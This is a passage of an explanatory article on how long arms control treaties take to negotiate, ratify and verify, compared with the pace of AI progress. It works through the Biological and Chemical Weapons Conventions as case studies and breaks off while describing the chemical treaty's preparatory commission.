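# How Long Arms Control Treaties Take, Compared with the Pace of AI Progress

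## The stages of a treaty and the objection that treaties are too slow

An arms control treaty is a legally binding agreement between states that limits the production, deployment or use of a weapon. It may have only two parties, like the main nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, or be open to every state, like the Chemical Weapons Convention. In recent years, a number of people have proposed such treaties for artificial intelligence (AI). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has published one proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which includes draft articles and commentary.

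A common objection to AI treaties, the speed objection, is that AI advances too fast for states to agree a treaty, bring it into force and verify it in time to matter. Arms control treaties have taken anything from weeks to decades, while leading AI developers now replace their models within months. Whether the objection holds depends partly on which steps take up the time and who can prolong them.

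### Getting to a text

A treaty begins as an item on an agenda, and most proposals never get further. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts, and acknowledges that the group leaned towards Western views. According to Bennett, governments usually act after a disaster or when a threat is imminent, and the treaties that succeed tend to have a powerful state behind them. Relations between the major powers also have to be good enough for them to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but the talks ended when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

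A government can delay this stage by giving the subject a low priority. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, says states disagree radically about how important and strategic AI will be, so they budget differently for it and take it more or less seriously. Governments can still do useful work during the delay. According to Bennett, several governments had worked on ways to verify a chemical weapons ban for 30 years before the treaty came about.

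The next stage is a negotiating mandate, a decision by some body that talks will take place on a given subject and under given rules. The choice of body can determine whether a mandate is granted. The United Nations General Assembly can grant one by majority vote, but the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva for the nuclear-weapon states and 60 others, needs consensus for all its decisions under rule 18 of its rules of procedure (2003).

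Under a consensus rule, any one participating state can block a decision. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), written by two officials of the UN disarmament office, distinguishes consensus from unanimity. Consensus means that no state formally objects, and a state may let a text pass while putting its reservations on record. In Geneva, the rule applies to procedural decisions as well as to the final text. The Conference must adopt a new agenda at the start of each annual session, then a programme of work, then a mandate for the subsidiary body that will negotiate, and an objection at any of these points can delay the rest. Changing the rules also requires consensus, because it takes a decision of the Conference.

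As a result, the Conference has held no substantive negotiation since its talks on a nuclear test ban in the mid-1990s. Some members want a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Others give priority to a convention against all nuclear weapons, or to guarantees for states without them. Ebo and Prizeman add that a lone objector may be giving cover to other delegations that share its view. Some of Bennett's interviewees thought that many of these blocks were unrelated to the subject under discussion, and that governments used them to extract concessions elsewhere.

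In formal talks, the parties turn a mandate into a treaty text. Someone writes a first draft, and then small groups chosen by the chairperson do much of the work, often late at night, negotiating technical definitions and the rights of inspectors. The talks move only as fast as the slowest party. Disagreements within governments also cause delay, as ministries and intelligence services dispute what to offer, and new diplomats sometimes don't know why their country contested a clause. Bennett concludes that shorter negotiations generally succeed more often, mainly because fewer outside events have time to disrupt them. The major exception is the chemical weapons talks, which were long but successful.

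Adoption fixes a treaty's wording. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules for this stage and the later ones. Adopting a text requires the consent of all the states that drew it up or, at an international conference, a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. A vote can therefore adopt a treaty over a state's objection, but the treaty binds only states that consent to it. The General Assembly adopted the nuclear test ban by vote in 1996, after the Conference on Disarmament had failed to agree on it. India voted against the treaty and remained free not to join.

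### From signature to working verification

Governments then sign the treaty. For most arms control treaties, signing does not by itself bind a state to the terms. But under the United Nations convention, a state that has signed must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty, and it usually follows approval at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must agree, so 34 of the 100 senators can stop a treaty that the president has signed. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) describes several treaties that were delayed or blocked after signature. START I, which reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, was signed in 1991 but did not enter into force until late 1994, after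 the Soviet Union had broken up. START II, signed in 1993, never entered into force. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999.

Entry into force is the date on which a treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. Negotiators can set the condition for this in the treaty. If they don't, every state that took part in drawing up the text must first consent to be bound. Large treaties commonly require a certain number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65, from any states, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 states named in an annex. A willing state can take the place of a reluctant one if only the number counts, but any state the treaty names can prevent it from entering into force for everyone by not ratifying it.

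Negotiators have reasons for setting a high threshold for entry into force. A government that ratifies early pays for new institutions and accepts limits while its rivals do neither. Bennett gives the example of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons: if most sales took place between countries outside the treaty, it would achieve little and might even make unregulated trade look normal. However, the United Nations convention allows states to agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force.

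A treaty in force may still lack any means of verifying who obeys it. Verification consists of declarations, monitoring and inspections, and it needs an organisation with a budget, trained staff, instruments and settled procedures for entering a site. Bennett's interviewees consistently described it as perhaps the hardest single element to negotiate and put into practice, and it can take decades to establish. Governments can slow it down by withholding money or refusing access. The pharmaceutical industry feared that the Chemical Weapons Convention would expose its trade secrets, and negotiators had to devise an elaborate mechanism to protect them.

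States can start work early by creating a preparatory commission, a temporary body that builds the treaty's organisation before the treaty is in force. They can also leave out verification, which makes a text much easier to agree on. National intelligence services will still detect some violations, but governments will be less confident in what they know and often unable to act on it openly.

### Three durations and the choice of a start date

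The stages give three lengths of time to measure. Negotiating time runs from the start of formal talks on a text to its adoption or signature. Waiting time runs from the opening for signature to entry into force. Build-up time is how long it takes to make verification work in practice. It may begin before entry into force, so adding the three together could count some years twice.

A treaty's waiting time can be much longer than its negotiating time. The conference that produced the United Nations convention on treaties opened on 26 March 1968 and adopted the text on 22 May 1969, a negotiating time of just under fourteen months. The convention opened for signature the next day and entered into force on 27 January 1980, a waiting time of ten years and eight months, even though it required no weapons counts or inspectors.

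When measuring how long a treaty took, the start date is harder to choose than the end date. The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013. According to Bennett's chronology, the Assembly had passed a first resolution in 2006, which referred only to exploring such a treaty. A working group open to a broad range of participants followed in 2008, and negotiations began in 2012. Adoption therefore came between six and seven years after the resolution, about five years after the working group started, and about one year after negotiations began. All three figures are correct, but only the last measures negotiating time, and a writer could make treaties look quick or slow by choosing among them. Where governments did decades of technical work before the talks, the choice of start date can change the figure by more than ten years.

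### How people measure the pace of AI

AI progress has no formal milestones like the signing of a treaty, so observers measure it in other units. One is the model generation, a major numbered release by a leading developer, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6. The unit is rough because it has no agreed definition and each company decides when a model deserves a new number.

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, if a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take skilled people about an hour, its 50% time horizon is about one hour, even if the model finishes them in a few minutes. The same model has a shorter horizon at a stricter success rate, such as 80%.

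Doubling time is how long a measured quantity, here usually the time horizon, takes to double. If it stays constant at *d*, the quantity grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d* over a period *T*. As a hypothetical example, if the doubling time were six months and a treaty took four years, the quantity would double eight times, a 256-fold increase.

### The speed objection as an argument

People usually put the objection in a sentence. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, for instance, lists among the obstacles to international AI agreements the slow pace of policymaking, particularly between countries, which has let technology outrun the institutions that are supposed to keep it in check. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises to reach its conclusion:

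1. Treaties take years to get from formal talks to working verification.
2. AI changes materially in months.
3. A treaty has no useful effect until it is in force and verified.
4. Nothing can shorten the process enough.
5. Therefore, states should not rely on treaties to control AI.

Supporters of an AI treaty can accept much of the first premise, which is about history. In the notes to its own draft treaty, MIRI counts nine years of work before START I in 1991.

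The important word in the second premise is "materially". A new model every few months is a problem for a treaty only if the changes affect what the treaty limits or how inspectors would check compliance. This happened with proposed limits on space weapons. Diplomats informally discussed several agreements in the 1970s, but Bennett reports that by the 1980s the thinking behind them was obsolete, because civil and military uses of satellites had become too entangled to separate.

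The third premise rests on distrust between rivals. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze on AI if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. If not, a signed treaty without working verification would restrain nobody. But the premise goes further, implying that nothing that happens earlier has any useful effect, including the duties of signatories and provisional application.

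The fourth premise is the broadest because it covers every possible shortcut, including talks among a few states, votes in place of consensus, a low threshold for entry into force, and verification work that begins before the talks. It would be false if any one shortcut, or some combination of them, shortened the process enough. How much is enough depends on how fast AI changes, so assessing the fourth premise requires figures for the second.

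Someone could accept the conclusion that governments should not rely on treaties and still want them to negotiate, as long as they also had other measures in place. Someone could also oppose AI treaties for reasons unrelated to speed. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that global AI safety depends on continued American leadership in innovation and not on more treaties. A person who agreed could oppose even a treaty that could be completed quickly.

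## The Biological Weapons Convention: in force in 1975, still without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents and toxins for hostile purposes, and requires them to destroy any they hold. It entered into force on 26 March 1975, less than seven years after Britain first suggested it. More than half a century later it still has no inspectors, so it remains unfinished if a treaty counts as finished only when states can check compliance.

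### Separating germs from gas

Governments had long treated biological and chemical weapons as one problem. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war but let states make and keep them, and a disarmament conference in the 1930s failed to go further. According to the UN disarmament office, UNODA, Britain proposed in 1968 to separate the two and deal with biological weapons first. It did so in a working paper to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, then the main negotiating forum in Geneva. *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, CBW Events' catalogue of documents from the talks, dates the paper to 6 August 1968. On 10 July 1969 the British disarmament minister, Frederick Mulley, presented a full draft. He explained in his announcement, recorded in Hansard under *Chemical and biological warfare*, that it would ban production and possession as well as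 use.

Chemical weapons were harder to ban than biological ones. Armies had used them on a large scale and many kept stocks to deter others, so governments would want strong proof that their rivals had given them up. Few commanders relied on biological weapons, which act slowly and can spread back to the side that releases them. The British expected a separate treaty on biological weapons to be quicker, and they offered a pledge to keep negotiating on chemical weapons afterwards. The Soviet Union, its allies and a number of other governments wanted a single treaty covering both. Some of those other governments feared that a ban on biological weapons alone would reduce the pressure to reach a chemical agreement.

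Criticism of American chemical and biological weapons had been growing at home, especially after an accident in March 1968 killed more than 6,000 sheep near an army proving ground in Utah. President Nixon ordered a review, and on 25 November 1969 he renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Canada, Sweden and Britain followed by declaring that they had no such weapons and did not intend to make any. The renunciation also made inspections matter less to Washington, because the United States had decided to disarm whatever its rivals did and so had less reason to insist on checking them.

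It did not change the Soviet position, and the talks produced no agreement in 1970. The 1971 session of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, as the enlarged Geneva forum was now called, began on 23 February, with the Soviet delegation still insisting that chemical and biological weapons be dealt with together. On 30 March it submitted a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. That day, Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that on first reading the Soviet draft looked very similar to the British one. The Soviet government's motives are still a matter of conjecture. It got no limit on anyone's chemical weapons in return, only a promise of further talks, and its later conduct makes it at least possible that it saw little to lose in a ban without inspectors.

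The negotiations then moved quickly. Secretary of State Rogers sent Nixon a memorandum on them on 23 April, and Kissinger (1971) relayed the president's approval for "moving ahead promptly". The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts on 5 August, and the Geneva committee finished its work on 28 September.

The agreed text contained no inspections. The British draft had not provided for routine inspections either, but it had included an automatic investigation by the UN Secretary-General if a state complained that someone had used biological weapons against it. The joint text left this out, which made the British unhappy, and on 6 August the *Financial Times* ran the headline "UK refuses to sponsor germ war ban draft". In November a member of parliament asked whether the government would try to restore the investigation. The minister, Joseph Godber, answered that the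 new text covered much the same ground as the British original, although it stemmed directly from the Soviet redraft (Hansard, 1971).

The General Assembly adopted the convention on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, according to the international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov. It opened for signature in April 1972.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| British working paper, 6 August 1968 | British draft, 10 July 1969 | 11 months |
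| British draft | Nixon's renunciation, 25 November 1969 | 4½ months |
| Nixon's renunciation | Soviet draft, 30 March 1971 | 16 months |
| Soviet draft | Identical US and Soviet drafts, 5 August 1971 | 4 months |
| Identical drafts | End of the Geneva talks, 28 September 1971 | 54 days |
| End of the Geneva talks | Adoption, 16 December 1971 | 79 days |
| Adoption | Opening for signature, 10 April 1972 | 116 days |
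| Opening for signature | Entry into force, 26 March 1975 | 2 years, 11½ months |

Measured from the British draft, formal negotiations took two years and five months. More than two-thirds of that time passed before the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons. States adopted the treaty eight and a half months later.

The convention entered into force just under three years after it opened for signature, a longer wait than the negotiations had taken. It needed only 22 ratifications, but these had to include Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, the three depositaries that kept the official copies of the treaty. The delay in Washington was mainly about another treaty. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee tied the convention to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which the United States had never ratified, and senators disagreed with the administration about whether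 the protocol covered the tear gas and herbicides that American forces had used in Vietnam. The Senate approved both treaties on 16 December 1974, exactly three years after the General Assembly adopted the convention.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union already had a military biological weapons programme when it signed the convention in 1972. The next year, its leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other agents. The programme kept growing after the convention entered into force and came to employ tens of thousands of people.

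In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, the text of an American official's speech, puts the toll at more than 100 deaths, but researchers who later traced the victims documented fewer than 70. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By March 1980 Western governments were pressing Moscow for an explanation, but the convention gave them few means of obtaining one. It allows a state to call for consultations or to lodge a complaint with the Security Council, which may then investigate, but the Soviet Union could veto any decision there. No government lodged a complaint over Sverdlovsk. Russia lodged the first complaint under the convention in 2022, accusing the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, and the Council rejected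 the investigation that Russia asked for.

Insiders exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, fourteen and a half years after the convention entered into force. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, banned the work. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalogue of documents, quotes a headline from the newspaper *Izvestiya*, "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived". In September 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years without settling the matter. American officials still complain that Russia never properly declared the programme's end and that, under Vladimir Putin, it again denies that the programme existed.

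Inspections might have caught all this much earlier, but the central difficulty is dual use. As Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate work from a covert programme. Biopreparat's civilian cover exploited that ambiguity. Soviet governments also refused to admit foreign arms inspectors until the second half of the 1980s, so a British or American demand for inspections in 1971 would most likely have produced no treaty.

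The ban did some good even without verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the researcher Richard Guthrie, says the convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many commentators had feared. This counts against the strict form of the speed objection's third premise, that a treaty has no useful effect until it is verified. But that benefit matters little if one determined violator can cause the harm a treaty is meant to prevent, and in this case the violator was one of the two states that had written the final text.

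### The attempt to add verification, 1991 to 2001

States did not start serious work on verification until September 1991, sixteen and a half years after the convention entered into force. That month, a review conference, where the parties examine the treaty roughly every five years, appointed a group of government experts known as VEREX. The group met four times between March 1992 and September 1993 to judge whether verification was scientifically and technically feasible. It had no mandate to negotiate. The experts examined 21 possible measures. Some, such as declarations and the monitoring of scientific publications, could be done remotely, while others, such as interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring by instruments, required access to a site. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could make the convention more effective.

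A special conference in September 1994 acted on this finding by mandating talks. Dando and Whitby (2025), who supported the effort from outside government, date the history of the verification protocol from that meeting. The negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, first met in January 1995, so the parties took three years and four months to move from asking whether verification was possible to discussing how to do it.

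By the spring of 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had assembled a compromise text of about 210 pages. Under it, states would declare the sites most relevant to the treaty each year, including biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. Staff of a new international organisation would visit a random selection of the declared sites, and could ask for clarification if a declaration looked wrong or incomplete. A state that suspected a violation could request an investigation, either at a particular facility or in an area where it believed someone had used a biological weapon.

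On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft and that further changes would not alter that. He argued that it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons. He also said it would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The measures could be both too weak and too intrusive if visits went mainly to declared sites. A cheating state would leave its secret plant off the list, and most visits would go to honest states with large biotechnology industries.

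Supporters of the protocol replied that declarations and visits build up a picture of what is normal in a country, which makes an undeclared plant easier to notice, and that investigators could be sent on request to undeclared sites. No one tested either view, because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American decision ended the negotiation six and a half years after the first session. Several other delegations had serious reservations about the text, and the American refusal spared them from having to block it themselves. At a review conference that December, the United States called for an end to the group's mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year.

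The United States kept its position after a change of president. Tucker, in *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification*, reports that the Obama administration told the parties in December 2009 that "a legally binding protocol would not achieve meaningful verification or greater security". The delay is hard to blame entirely on slow diplomacy, because the most powerful party had decided, under two administrations with very different attitudes to treaties, that it did not want a binding protocol.

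### The Working Group and the American AI proposal

The next opening came in December 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference created a Working Group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally binding measures" (mandate quoted in Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, later said this broke a 21-year deadlock. Verification is only one of the group's seven topics, which also include scientific advice, national laws and help for poorer countries.

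The group's four-year schedule includes only 60 working days on matters of substance, or twelve weeks, by the count in the CBW Events reports. It works by consensus. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, hoped to finish in December 2025, but the group failed to agree on a report. The annual Meeting of States Parties that followed was scheduled for three days but closed after one because Russia had blocked the agenda.

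On 23 September 2025, after 24 years of American resistance to verification talks, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to Fluegel, Russia quickly called the idea brilliant. Fluegel thought the offer was worth more as a political signal than as a technical plan. He reported that experts disagreed about how useful AI would be for verification, but that none of them expected it to fill the gap in the convention by itself.

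The United States turned out to have hardly any plan for the system. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by someone who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, describes what followed. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a document explaining the proposal. On 22 October, the United States described the system more broadly to a General Assembly committee, as "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcing, verifying and implementing the convention. The American delegation submitted no working paper to the December session. Instead, it held a lunchtime side event on 15 December. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of "What exactly is AI?"

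At the event, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He did not raise verification until his last paragraph and, according to The Trench, did not connect it with AI. When an NGO representative asked how anyone would establish that an AI verification tool worked, the speakers avoided the question.

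Several of DiNanno's suggestions might be useful, but most would help a state carry out its own duties. To check on a state that may be lying, an AI system would need data that the state had not chosen or doctored, which raises the argument about access to sites again. In August 2026 the CBW Events reports recorded several American interventions in the Working Group, none of them about AI verification. One raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification, the point on which the United States had disagreed with the protocol's supporters in 2001.

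The August session made progress. On its second day Meyer announced that the delegations had formally agreed 90.6% of the draft report. By the end the figure was 93.5%, although this included passages that they had accepted only informally. These percentages somewhat overstate the progress, because every agreed paragraph remains provisional until the whole report passes, and the unfinished parts include the most difficult ones. Delegations still disagreed about the role of consensus in the bodies that the report would create, the powers of the annual meeting and restrictions on trade in biological materials. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, singles out the trade restrictions as deeply contested. Delegates also spent some of their scarce time on smaller questions, such as checking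 old documents in six languages to establish whether "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years.

At the start of December 2026, the group therefore had a nearly complete draft but no agreed report, and only one session left, scheduled for 7–11 December according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026). Meanwhile, the list of demands has kept growing. In late November, Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel, and risks that AI makes possible. The Tenth Review Conference, which would act on the report, is due in 2027, and the parties are to choose its dates at their annual meeting on 14–16 December.

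Bencini warned in August that without an agreement the process could implode and send the parties back to where they stood in 2021. Even an agreement would not bring inspections soon. The draft report would set up another working group, open to all parties, to develop verification measures that might or might not be legally binding. Meyer has cautioned that anything the 2027 conference cannot put into effect immediately may have to wait for the next one, in 2032. If the new group started in 2027 and took as long as the Ad Hoc Group did, it would have a text in about 2034, which states would still have to ratify.

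## The Chemical Weapons Convention: long talks, then rapid inspection

When governments agreed the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspections, they promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. They needed another twenty years to produce a text, but this treaty set up an inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and requires its parties to destroy any they hold. It entered into force on 29 April 1997, and the first inspection began 33 days later.

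### Sixteen years to get a negotiating mandate

Chemical weapons went onto the agenda of the Geneva disarmament committee on 15 August 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For almost twelve years, delegations discussed them only in plenary meetings. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), the online edition of a guide that the UN's disarmament research institute produced during the talks, shows that delegations disagreed over verification. Western governments demanded international on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union and its allies opposed.

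At a summit in Moscow in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to work out a joint proposal. Their talks lapsed in 1980 without producing one. But NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by the Indian authority that carries out the convention, credits the American and Soviet experts with several elements that later became part of it, including controls on precursors (the ingredients of chemical weapons), a permanent secretariat and a combination of routine and challenge inspections.

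On 17 March 1980 the Geneva forum set up a working group on chemical weapons, but only to define the issues that negotiations would have to cover. Four years later it gave the group's successor, an ad hoc committee, a mandate to negotiate the convention "except for its final drafting". Most delegations wanted to delete those words, which they took as a sign that not everyone was serious about finishing. The United States was the main opponent of the change and, as UNIDIR notes, never publicly explained why.

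The United States also supplied a full draft treaty, which Vice President George H. W. Bush presented in Geneva on 18 April 1984. The Soviet Union dismissed it at once, but delegations used its structure for what they called the rolling text, a running draft that they updated every session. They left agreed wording unmarked, put disputed wording in brackets, and recorded reservations in footnotes. By 1989 the list of articles had hardly changed since 1984, but the technical annexes had grown enormously.

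Published figures for the length of the talks differ by a factor of two. *Chemical weapons*, a page by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, gives 24 years, which fits a count from the 1968 agenda. UNODA gives 12, which fits a count from the working group. *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (2022), by Walker, who worked on the subject at the British Foreign Office from 1985, counts some twenty years from the signing of the biological treaty in 1972. All three counts end in September 1992. The negotiations took about eight and a half years from the 1984 mandate, or a little longer if the mandate is dated to 1983, as the chairman of the final talks dated it.

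### Challenge inspections and chemical plants

Two disputes took up much of those eight and a half years. One was about challenge inspections, which let a party that suspects a violation have any site in another country inspected at short notice. The Soviet Union resisted them until 6 August 1987, when its foreign minister told the Conference on Disarmament that his government would accept them with no right of refusal. That October, Soviet officers showed foreign delegations the munitions at their Shikhany chemical weapons base.

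Western governments then had to think harder about letting foreign inspectors into their own secret sites. When the Soviet Union was certain to refuse, the United States had asked for inspections anywhere at any time. In July 1991 it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a more cautious version, which gave the inspected state more time and more control over access.

Delegations still disagreed widely about inspections in the last months of the talks. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which the German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, issued with his draft text, sets out their positions. Some would have allowed an inspected state only a few hours to prepare, while others wanted 72 or 144 hours, and someone had suggested six months. Some wanted inspectors to have almost unrestricted access, while others wanted the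 right, in exceptional cases, to offer them only a flight over the site. Delegations also disagreed about whether the new organisation's Executive Council, a body of about forty states, should have to approve each inspection request.

Von Wagner's draft offered a compromise on most of these differences. A state requesting an inspection would not have to name the location until 12 hours before the inspectors landed. The Executive Council would then have 12 hours to stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only by a three-quarters majority of all its members. The inspected state would normally have to give access within 48 hours, and in all cases within 120. It could cover equipment or close off rooms that had nothing to do with chemical weapons, provided it made every reasonable effort to show its compliance in other ways.

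The other long dispute was about ordinary chemical plants. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is also a raw material for plastics, and thiodiglycol, which can be made into mustard gas, is used in inks and dyes. Negotiators sorted the chemicals of concern into three lists, or schedules, according to how dangerous they were and how much industry used them. They struggled to agree on how far beyond these lists inspectors should go. Some delegations wanted close inspection of a few plants, others wanted light checks on many, and a third group wanted no inspections outside the schedules. Even the difference between a "plant" and a "plant site" led to what the chairman called "most intractable negotiating problems".

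Trial inspections helped the negotiations. In February 1989 the United States ran one at a private chemical plant to find out whether inspectors could learn what they needed without disrupting the business. The Soviet Union and others then held their own. But much of the dispute ended only when the negotiators agreed to leave some questions open. Under von Wagner's draft, sites that made more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals would have to be declared from the start, with a threshold of 30 tonnes for plants making compounds of phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Inspections of these sites would begin only in the fourth year after entry into force, when the parties would have some experience to go on. The chairman had concluded that no one could settle such practical questions in the abstract.

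The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is on the schedules, including chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Walker considers this one of the negotiators' main achievements. Inspectors use the schedules only to decide where to look, and the schedules can be slow to change. After the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury on 4 March 2018, the parties took until 27 November 2019 to agree to add the Novichok family, and the additions took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

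### How the talks ended

Better relations between Washington and Moscow did more to finish the treaty than any drafting device. On 23 September 1989, in Wyoming, the two governments agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons and try out inspections, according to the PIR Center, a Russian think tank. In February 1990 their foreign ministers agreed on a plan to speed up the Geneva talks, and on 1 June Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The agreement never entered into force, but it showed other governments that the two countries with the most chemical weapons were prepared to give up nearly all of them.

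Fear of chemical weapons had also grown. Iraq had used them against Iran for much of the 1980s, and this helped speed up the talks, according to EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*. In early 1991 coalition troops had gone to war with Iraq expecting gas attacks. In May 1991 Bush gave up two positions that had made a total ban impossible. The United States would no longer insist on a right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the convention was in force, or on keeping a small reserve until every country able to make them had joined.

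Von Wagner wrote that "a real sense of urgency" had developed only since that year, although agreement had looked possible since the mid-1980s. In March 1992 Australia presented a complete draft with compromises on the open points. Von Wagner issued his own draft on 22 June. It kept what delegations had agreed and added his own solutions where they had not. Russia had raised a new problem in February, when it warned that it might be unable to destroy its weapons within the long-accepted ten years. Delegations came close to agreement on an older problem, the use of tear gas in war, only in the last week before the draft. The United States accepted the text on 23 July, and von Wagner offered a few more changes on 7 August. The Conference adopted the convention on 3 September, 73 days after his draft.

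These negotiations took place under the consensus rule, in the same forum that became deadlocked after its nuclear test ban talks a few years later. The rule had not changed in 1991, but the leading governments now wanted the treaty. They were able to finish it in eighteen months partly because they already had a draft that experts had been refining for seven years, and they had tried out inspections in real factories.

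### Waiting for 65 ratifications

The convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed within three days. According to the US State Department's *Article XXI Entry Into Force*, the treaty would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. The earliest possible date was therefore 13 January 1995, which would have required 65 ratifications by mid-July 1994.

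They missed it by more than two years. Anil Wadhwa, the spokesman of the new organisation, said in an interview published by the Stanley Center that he and his colleagues had expected the convention to enter into force two years earlier, but governments needed the time to complete their procedures. Many had to pass laws requiring private companies to report on their chemicals and admit inspectors. Some also preferred to wait for the United States and Russia. Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, and the convention entered into force 180 days later, on 29 April 1997. The wait lasted four years and three and a half months, about half as long as the negotiations.

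President Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993. The Senate scheduled a vote for September 1996, nearly three years later, but the White House withdrew the treaty on the day of the vote, as Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, recalled in the Congressional Record. Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, had opposed it, and the administration did not have the votes. Opponents argued that the states most likely to use chemical weapons would stay outside the treaty or cheat, while American companies would bear the cost of inspections.

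The convention could legally take effect without the Senate's approval, because it needed ratification by any 65 states. Once Hungary had ratified, the Senate came under pressure to act. If the United States was not a party by 29 April, it would have no seat on the first Executive Council, its citizens could not serve as inspectors, and its chemical companies would eventually face trade restrictions. Helms held hearings to discredit the treaty, and its fate was still uncertain in early April, according to the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms control. On 17 April the Senate's leaders agreed to hold a vote. Dole publicly changed his mind the day before the vote. Clinton wrote to Trent Lott, the majority leader, that he would "be prepared to withdraw" from the convention in certain circumstances (Roanoke Times, 1997), and Lott announced his support in the closing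 hours of the debate.

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) accepted the 28 conditions senators had attached. The United States ratified on 25 April, four days before the convention entered into force. The same day, the Russian parliament put off its own decision, citing "very difficult economic conditions", according to RFE/RL (1997). Russia joined that December, so for its first seven months the convention did not bind the country with the world's largest stock of chemical weapons.

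### What the preparatory commission built

The negotiators had planned for the wait. Von Wagner's draft of June 1992 included a text establishing a preparatory commission, and the signatories set up the commission on the day the convention opened for signature. It first met in The Hague on 8 February 1993, less than four weeks later. Its job was to build the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which would carry out the inspections.

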